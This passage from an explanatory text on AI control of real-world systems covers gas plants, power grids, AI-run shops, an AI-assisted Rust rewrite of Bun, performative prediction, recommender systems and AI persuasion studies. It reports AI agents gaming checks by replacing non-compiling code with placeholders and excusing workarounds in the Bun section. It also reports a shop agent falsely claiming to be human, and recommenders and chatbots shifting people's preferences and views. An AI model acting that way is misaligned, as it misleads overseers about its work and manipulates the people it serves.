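A controller could also use a smaller push by acting sooner, which gives the atmosphere longer to amplify it. But acting earlier makes the outcome less predictable, Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, said in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*. He said he wasn't sure where the best compromise between energy use and predictability lies.

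An invented example shows why the two are linked. Suppose small differences in a storm's position double every day, forecasters know its current position to within 5 km, and a controller wants to move it 300 km.

| Days ahead | Push needed (km) | Final uncertainty (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 10 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 160 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 640 |

Acting early enough to halve the push doubles the uncertainty in the forecast, because the same growth amplifies both the push and the forecast error. Seven days ahead, a tiny push is enough to move the storm by 300 km, but the controller can't tell where the storm would have gone otherwise, so it might push a storm that would have missed the coast into a city.

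Feedback helps greatly. If the controller can measure the storm's position to within 5 km every day and push it again, it can start seven days ahead with the 2.3 km push and then correct errors as they appear. Each correction would be 15 km or less, and the final uncertainty would be only 10 km. But the controller needs a way to push the storm every day, wherever the storm has gone. Emanuel doubts that cloud seeding is the best tool, since it works only in certain weather conditions.

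He also pointed out that a simulated nudge in the *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* essay moved Sandy by about 320 km but still brought it dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket. He said a controller that saved New Jersey by destroying Nantucket could face lawsuits. Huang told Gizmodo that an operational system would need to steer a storm continuously towards the open ocean and correct its path at each step. Her team hopes to eventually try this on a real storm far from any populated coast.

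## Factories, power grids and firms

Factories are much easier for an AI system to control than the weather, because engineers build them with sensors and valves for that purpose. Automatic controllers already hold a plant's temperatures, pressures and flows near their settings, and an AI system could take over some of those settings. Power grids are harder to control, because many operators act on the same network. Firms are harder still, because nobody can list in advance what might go wrong.

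### Learned controllers in a gas plant

In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that AI agents were running part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. The plant's acid gas removal unit washes these out with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases and reuses it. Using more amine cleans the natural gas more thoroughly but takes more steam and pumping.

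The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Letting a program experiment like this on a live gas plant would be reckless. Yokogawa (2025) describes a more cautious route:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the agents in it.
2. They evaluated the agents' reliability before connecting them to anything real.
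3. They linked the agents to the plant's existing control system, so that its safety functions still applied.
4. They introduced the agents in three phases, covering more sections of the unit each time, until the agents controlled its core process.

Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account, adds that the plant's interlocks stayed intact. An interlock is a simple mechanism that blocks a command or shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit, regardless of the controller's commands. The agents can therefore waste steam or force a shutdown, but they should not be able to push the pressure past its limit.

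The precautions cover different mistakes. An agent trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator left out foaming in the amine, the agent might learn to run the unit in a way that made real amine foam. A staged rollout gives engineers a chance to notice this in one section before it affects the rest. Interlocks protect against the dangers their designers thought of, but they don't stop a controller from slowly wearing out the equipment while staying within every limit.

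Yokogawa reports that the agents cut amine and steam use by 10–15% and power use by about 5%, and that operators had to intervene much less often. These are initial figures, published while the company was still evaluating the installation. Yokogawa doesn't say how long it measured the savings or what baseline it used. Its statement quotes an Aramco executive, Khalid Al Qahtani, who praises the collaboration but gives no numbers.

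Savings of this size are plausible because steadier control lets a plant run closer to its limits. Suppose the cleaned gas may contain at most 4 units of hydrogen sulphide, and the level swings 2 units either way. The plant has to aim for 2. If a better controller reduces the swings to 1 unit, the plant can aim for 3 and use less amine. But if the previous controller was badly tuned, engineers might have got some of these savings by retuning it.

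Yokogawa also claims that its agents can handle new situations "to a certain extent". This ability matters more for safety than the savings do, but neither Yokogawa nor Engineer Live gives test results for it. The best evidence of long-term operation comes from an earlier installation at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the same algorithm operated two valves there for a year and remains in everyday use. This is also the company's own account, and two valves are a small part of a chemical plant.

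### Forecasts, advice and automatic action on the grid

AI can help run a power grid by forecasting demand or wind power, advising the people in the control room, or acting on the grid directly. Each role gives it a different degree of control. If a bad forecast leads operators to buy too little reserve power, they can correct that as the day goes on, but a bad automatic action takes effect before anyone sees it.

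Forecasting and monitoring are the best-established uses of AI. RAND, an American research organisation, describes grid operators in the United States and elsewhere using AI to monitor transmission lines and predict swings in supply and demand. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* argues that the electricity sector suits AI because it has plenty of data and clear measures of success, such as price and reliability.

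Using AI to advise grid operators was newer in 2026. That year's general meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, an engineers' association, included a panel on field experience with generative and agentic AI, which involved California's grid operator, a national laboratory and an electricity research institute. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro presents lessons from the panel. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, a software vendor that has been demonstrating an "Operator Assistant" at trade shows. Organisations that run grids were evidently trying such tools by then, but a vendor's account is weak evidence of how many relied on them.

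Earlier chatbots were not ready for this work. E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a B-minus on the easiest questions in an Electric Power Research Institute test, even with multiple-choice prompts to help them. Every model did badly on the hardest open-ended questions. Much stronger models had replaced these by late 2026, so the results are little guide to what the technology can do now.

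The documented cases of automatic action are narrow. RAND mentions AI that isolates faults and AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the building controllers more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

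It is harder to establish how much AI acted on large grids in 2026 without an operator's approval. Even an assistant that only makes recommendations controls the grid in practice if operators accept all of them.

### When too many operators have AI

A controller that works well alone may work badly once neighbouring systems have one too. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review.

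The grid model is adapted from an existing game-theory model and has two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much to draw for their customers. Each operator's payoff depends on its own costs or benefits and on a heavy penalty that grows with the gap between supply and demand. The score for the whole grid is the sum of the costs and benefits minus the penalty, and its best value is near zero.

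Each run lasted 1,000 turns. On every turn, the program cut some operators off from the network at random and picked one operator to reconsider its plans. Unless it was cut off, that operator chose action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff from the action and the sum covers every action on the operator's menu. A higher $T$ makes the best action more likely, but bad ones always keep some chance.

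In the main experiment, AI affected only how many actions operators could choose from. Operators with AI could choose any available action, while those without it could choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each level of adoption.

| Operators with the full menu | Result |
|---|---|
| One generator and one aggregator | Slow climb, with an average final score of about −15,000 |
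| A few of each | Fast and fairly stable climb, to about −16,000 |
| Six, all of the same kind | Slow climb towards the best score |
| More of each, up to twelve | Very fast climb, but more runs then fall towards about −4.5 million |
| None, though AI operators keep their other advantages | Stable at about −970,000 |

(The paper is unclear about the size of "a few", giving three of each kind in one passage and six in another.)

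Rare mistakes explain the fall. Suppose $T$ is 1, and an operator would earn 0 by staying put, −1 by making a small change and −5 by making a large one. The operator makes the large change about 0.5% of the time. If every operator has that option, a run of 1,000 turns has a 99% chance of at least one such mistake. If only a tenth of them have it, the chance is 39%, because operators with short menus can't make the large change.

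The grid also has trouble recovering from a mistake. The next operator may be the wrong kind to make up for it, may not be able to move far enough, or may make another mistake. In Tapia and colleagues' replication of the original model, no run that reached the poor equilibrium returned to the best score.

The researchers tried three other advantages that AI might bring: more frequent decisions, fewer disconnections and a more reliable choice of the best action. None of these caused the slip. In the model, operators without AI can't move far enough to repair a large error. RAND's popular summary instead explains the result by saying that these operators struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but in the model they don't try to interpret anyone.

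The paper recommends human oversight and a limit on how far any AI system can move at once. But when every operator had a short menu, the grid scored far below the mixed grids, although it avoided the worst outcome (last row of the table). Having a few operators who could make large moves seems to have helped, as long as most could not.

This result is not a forecast for real grids. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. Their version has no power lines that can overload, so it can't produce a cascading blackout. It also lacks a central authority. They suggest that such an authority might rescue the grid by moving several players at once, and real grids usually have a system operator with some power to do that. They varied one capability at a time, so an AI with both many options and much better judgement might not cause the same problems.

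### AI agents as shopkeepers

The grid operator in that model chooses from a fixed set of actions and has a clear measure of success, whereas a shopkeeper has to decide what to sell, whom to trust and which problems are worth attention. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which the company's Claude models ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents.

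In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For about a day it also claimed to be human and promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer.

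The failure most relevant to control involved discounts. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up 99% of the customers. Claudius understood the objection and agreed with it. It announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius depended on notes it wrote for itself.

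For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices in a web browser. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so every purchase went through a person. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash's management.

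The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. The greenhouse controller had a similar problem when it relied on the thermostat's sensor, because an outer controller can't correct an error it also makes. Fixed procedures worked better. Anthropic had Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic.

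Even so, the agents needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them about a 1958 law against trading onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. It had become competent with honest customers but was still easy to fool, and it declared one employee chief executive after accepting another's unsupported claim about a vote.

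### A shop with human employees

Andon Labs expanded from one vending machine to shops and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The longest-running retail test is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude models.

Luna, an AI that runs a store in San Francisco, received $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how it chose the merchandise, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. It also sets prices and plans shifts. People unlock the doors and stock the shelves, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that they also greet customers. Andon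 Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab to violations.

A post published in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to a "Board" when stuck. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the staff describe Luna as a less independent manager. Kaia Rivera, one of the staff, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

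The shop is losing money, though reports differ on how much. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, and revenue and AI costs were each about $20,000. A month earlier, Entrepreneur reported that the shop was "down $62,000", but it may have mistaken the money left for the money lost.

The real loss is probably larger than etailment's figures suggest. The budget fell by $40,000 despite $20,000 of revenue, which implies spending of about $60,000. The AI cost $20,000, and five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500. That would leave about $2,500 for stock and three people's wages, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills with money from outside this budget.

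Luna overpriced a book, charging $48 when it normally sells for $25, but its failures to follow through over months are more revealing. After the shop opened, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did nothing until Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

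A newer model didn't solve this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged it as "no issue", News Anyway reports. Luna also approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson likes the gentle treatment of staff, but says that more ruthless models made more profit in tests.

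Luna makes far more decisions than an indirect controller would need to, but the shop has not reached its target. Parts of the process work only because people make the corrections Luna misses. Early success is a poor guide here. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks of a Stockholm café run by Mona, another of the lab's agents. Two weeks is too short to reveal a problem like the policy Luna forgot, which took months to cause a dismissal.

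### Porting Bun with one supervising engineer

In software, a group of AI agents has done much better with only occasional human correction. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of code. He used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and puts the cost at around $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

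Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, so he has a stake in the story. Outsiders can check some of his account. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it contained the unreleased Rust version of Bun, as Sumner had claimed.

Before any translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. One copy of Claude then translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning. Sumner tried this method on three files, then on all 1,448.

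None of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler, which checks a program before it can run, found about 16,000 errors once Claude had untangled the links between the program's parts. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600, but Sumner's own count is probably more accurate.) The workflows divided the errors among the agents, then ran Bun's existing tests and worked through the failures. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

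He could not have read everything. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 280 hours to read at one line per second, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. He monitored the workflows, read samples and stepped in when he saw a pattern of mistakes. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's work with commands that affected everybody's files, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, they began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and excusing their workarounds in long comments. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

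Sumner acted as the outer controller in a layered control system. He changed the process that produced the code and left individual errors to the agents, so one instruction could prevent thousands of bad lines. This is much closer to indirect control than anything at Andon Market.

It worked because errors were unusually easy to detect. The old program served as an exact reference for what the new one should do. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions, and on one platform they made about 1.39 million separate checks. Rerunning them cost little and harmed nobody. Any mistake could also be undone until Sumner merged the code. The Claude instances that wrote and reviewed the code may well have shared blind spots, as Seymour Cash and Claudius did, but the compiler and the tests were not subject to them.

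The new version passed every test, but the tests didn't cover every situation, and at least 19 errors still got through. The team has since fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from finished versions of a program, so the step ran during debugging but not for users. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

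The method should carry over to other work that has an exact reference and where trials take little effort and do no harm, such as moving other well-tested programs between languages. It carries over less well to new software, where someone first has to decide what the program should do and there is no old version to compare it with. The gas plant's simulator partly serves as a reference, but engineers can't be sure that it matches the plant. Luna can't test a price of $48 for a book before setting it. It learns only that few people bought the book, which could be because of the price, a quiet street or a lack of interest in the history of the atomic bomb.

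## Markets, platforms and public opinion

Unlike programs, traders, voters and shoppers change their behaviour because somebody is trying to steer them, sometimes before the controller has acted.

### When people anticipate the controller

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people base their plans partly on the policy they expect. This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. One of his examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When prices rise faster than people expected, the wages they agreed earlier become cheap for employers, who hire more. A simple version, with everything in percent, is

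$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. If they expect 2% and the central bank allows 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. Someone who studied only the data might conclude that two extra points of inflation always buy one point less unemployment. But if the bank allows 4% every year, people come to expect it. Unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation is twice as high as before.

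Steering an economy may still be possible under the critique, because expectations can also help a controller. If people believe a central bank's promise to bring inflation down, they moderate their price and wage increases, and the bank has less to do.

*Goodhart's law* concerns the measurements a controller relies on. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. For example, the Bank spent much of the 1970s penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, in the hope of restraining credit. The banks responded by guaranteeing short-term debts that companies sold to other investors. The companies still got credit, but it no longer showed up in the deposits the Bank was watching. When the Bank dropped the scheme in 1980, much of this business returned to the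 banks' books and the measured money supply jumped.

An AI system that used people's clicks, exam results or reported profits to decide how to steer them could run into both problems. People would adapt to its policy, and its measurements would gradually become worse indicators of what it was supposed to achieve.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a traffic app that forecasts a jam may send drivers elsewhere and prevent the jam.

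In their framework, $\theta$ stands for a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once people respond to that model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it makes this risk as low as possible. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces:

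$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The developer of a stable model has no reason to retrain it, even if a different model would have led to better results. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable one's.

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this settles at a stable model if

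$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\beta$ measures how strongly the best direction of adjustment depends on the data, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. If the loss is half the squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the data must move less than the prediction.

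Suppose an app forecasts the time to cross a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. Each week, the developer replaces the forecast with the average time measured the week before. In one town, a forecast of $\theta$ minutes leads to a real crossing time of $45 - 0.5\theta$. In another, where drivers react more strongly, it leads to $66 - 1.2\theta$. In both towns, 30 minutes is the only forecast that comes true.

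| Week | Mild reaction (minutes) | Strong reaction (minutes) | Strong reaction, half-sized updates (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 47.3 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 30.3 | 54.9 | 30.0 |

With the mild reaction, each error is half the size of the one before. With the strong reaction, each is 1.2 times as large, and the forecasts swing further from 30 every week. (On a real bridge the swings would eventually stop growing, because crossing times can't fall below zero.) The last column also shows the strong reaction, but the developer moves the forecast only halfway towards the latest measurement. Smaller corrections also stabilised the greenhouse in the earlier example. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a version of retraining that prevents large jumps in this way.

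If people react strongly enough to a model's predictions, there may be no single stable model, or finding one may be computationally intractable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a mixture of models can still be stable, however people respond.

A stable outcome can also be the worst one available. Suppose a fund takes a position of size $\theta$ in a share, at a cost of $\theta^2/2$, and its buying pushes the price up by $0.8\theta$. The profit is $0.8\theta^2 - 0.5\theta^2 = 0.3\theta^2$. If the fund assumes that last month's price rise will repeat regardless of what it buys, it will choose a position equal to that rise, so its position shrinks from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and on towards zero. Zero is the only stable position, and it earns less than any other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case with the same structure, in which retraining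 converges to the point of highest risk.

A fund that took into account its own effect on the price would buy as much as it could. It would then make money by moving the price, without having to predict anything. Similarly, training an AI system to minimise performative risk rewards it for changing people in ways that make its predictions more accurate.

### How far a platform can move people

Not everyone who makes predictions can do this. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how much a firm can change the people who use its service. Let $U$ be those people and $F$ the actions open to the firm, such as changes to a ranking. For each person $u$, $z(u)$ is their data if the firm carries on as before, and $z_f(u)$ is what their data would be under action $f$. The firm's *performative power* is

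$$P = \max_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

For example, suppose an online shop with 1,000 visitors could either swap its top two products, changing what 150 visitors buy, or hide the second product, changing what 220 buy. If each changed purchase counts as a distance of 1, the shop's power over purchases is 220/1,000, or 0.22.

In the paper's simple theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power. Personalisation increases a firm's power, while competition and outside options reduce it. A firm with little power can do no better than fit its model to the data it already has, so it has no reason to try to steer people. The paper also suggests estimating power where a platform's display changes abruptly, for example by comparing products that just make the first page of results with products that just miss it.

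The formula measures influence rather than control, because it counts movement in any direction. Shutting the shop's website would change every purchase, but the owner couldn't choose where the customers went instead.

### A recommender as a controller

The clearest example of a controller on a platform is its *recommender*, the program that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each person sees. It measures clicks, viewing time and replies, and its target is usually some form of engagement. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the user and their history, the action is the item recommended, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the effect of the recommendation on the user. The state includes the user's preferences, so the recommender's actions can change them.

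Suppose a woman clicks on 50% of the gardening posts she sees and 40% of the political ones. Each political post she sees makes her one percentage point more likely to click on the next one, up to 80%. A recommender that maximises the next click shows her only gardening posts and gets 50 clicks from 100 posts. One that maximises clicks over all 100 posts can get about 72 by showing her only political posts. Showing only politics gets more clicks than showing only gardening for any series longer than 21 posts. The recommender can learn to do this without a concept of politics, and without anyone intending to make her more political.

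*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that systems trained over long horizons generally have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. It proposes learning from past records how users' preferences change, predicting how a new recommender would change them, and penalising shifts outside a range considered safe. That range could be based on how preferences would have changed without interference. The method worked in simulations, but somebody still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

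It is also hard to tell from a platform's records whether this has happened. If a recommender gets better at predicting its users, it may have learned what they like, or they may have changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that the recommender may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. An analyst who saw only the woman's latest 50 posts would conclude that she was a keen reader of politics and that the recommender suited her well.

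*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content influences them. In the model, they can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of what the system recommends, while still getting some value from it. This defence depends on people noticing the influence, and field experiments suggest that many don't.

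### What happened when researchers changed the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on X without the company's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants completed the ten-day experiment. A language model checked each political post for eight themes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

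Participants then rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts rated it 2.11 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder. The researchers compare each difference to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. But both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small or about twice the estimates. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, and the researchers detected no change in how much people used X, reposted or liked posts.

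The experiment passes part of Ashby's test for control, because the researchers shifted people's feelings in whichever of two directions they chose. But they fixed each group's treatment in advance and never adjusted it in response to how anyone felt, so their plan was open-loop.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the platform's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm off and of switching it on. The table shows how people who switched differed, in percentage points, from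 similar users who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or how warmly they felt towards each party.

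The accounts people follow help to explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and turning it off does not undo those follows. If they had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

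This isn't quite a test of whether the effect reverses, because the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the result fits an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, in which switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes. People who left Facebook entirely for an experiment in 2018 did become less polarised, but leaving also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

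The evidence on emotions is weaker. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt about five points angrier (on a 100-point scale) while scrolling through a feed with more flagged posts, and five points less angry with fewer. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant effect, and they concluded that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion over the previous week, so it may have been less sensitive.

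A platform that has changed whom people follow can stop intervening, and those people will continue to choose the same content themselves, whereas a controller that loses access to the logistic map loses control within a few steps. However, Gauthier and colleagues don't show that anyone at X selected this political result. An algorithm built only to increase engagement could have produced it by accident, so their evidence supports calling it influence rather than control.

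### From one conversation to continued steering

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI models shifted views by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

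The debaters had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They later trained against the AI that had beaten them and reached 9.7 points, but still trailed it. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did. This restriction cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The more claims a persuader made, the more views shifted, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

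Talking to an AI also led people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than they did after an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become undetectable. When the donors received a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than most studies of AI persuasion.

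Each conversation was a feedback process, since the AI adapted its arguments to the replies, but nobody acted to maintain the effect over the following months. Continued steering would mean checking a person's view from time to time and talking to them again when it slipped. If the AI's effect faded smoothly, it would have dropped from 12.9 points to 10 in about six weeks. A persuader who could restore the full effect each time would then need eight or nine conversations a year to keep someone at least 10 points from where they would otherwise be. Both assumptions are untested. Most of the effect may have disappeared within days, and people may tire of hearing the same case.

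Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Several smaller studies examine parts of it:

- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that moral judgements were still shifted in the chatbot's direction two weeks after a conversation. Only about 45 people took part in the follow-up, and the result just reached statistical significance.
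- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that a moderate increase in intellectual humility hadn't faded after 14 days. Its dialogue encouraged reflection, which may last better than a position someone else has argued for.
- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and reports that emotional support shifted their preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. The researchers assigned topics, but the chatbot wasn't trying to hold anyone to a target.
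- *Talk2AI* (2026) collected persuasive conversations in which each participant discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks. Its data could show how persuasion changes with repetition, which most earlier studies couldn't because they tested a single exposure.

A convincing test of steering would give an AI a target for each person's opinion, above the starting point for some people and below it for others, and let it choose when to intervene over several months. It would also let opponents argue back. None of these studies ran such a test, so they provide only weak evidence that AI can control opinion lastingly, despite the strong evidence for one-off persuasion.

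### Setting the rules for a group

An AI can also steer people by changing the consequences of their choices, without arguing with them. Raphael Koster and colleagues tested this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). In their game, a manager hands out resources from a shared pool, and each player decides how much to return. Returned resources grow, so players can sustain the pool by being generous, but each does better in the short run by keeping more.

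The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then used these simulated players to train an AI manager to maximise the players' total earnings, and tested the manager on real people. The manager learned to be more generous when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to players who had returned too little. This produced higher and more equal earnings than the simpler rules tested. By studying the manager's behaviour, the researchers also wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players liked that version better.

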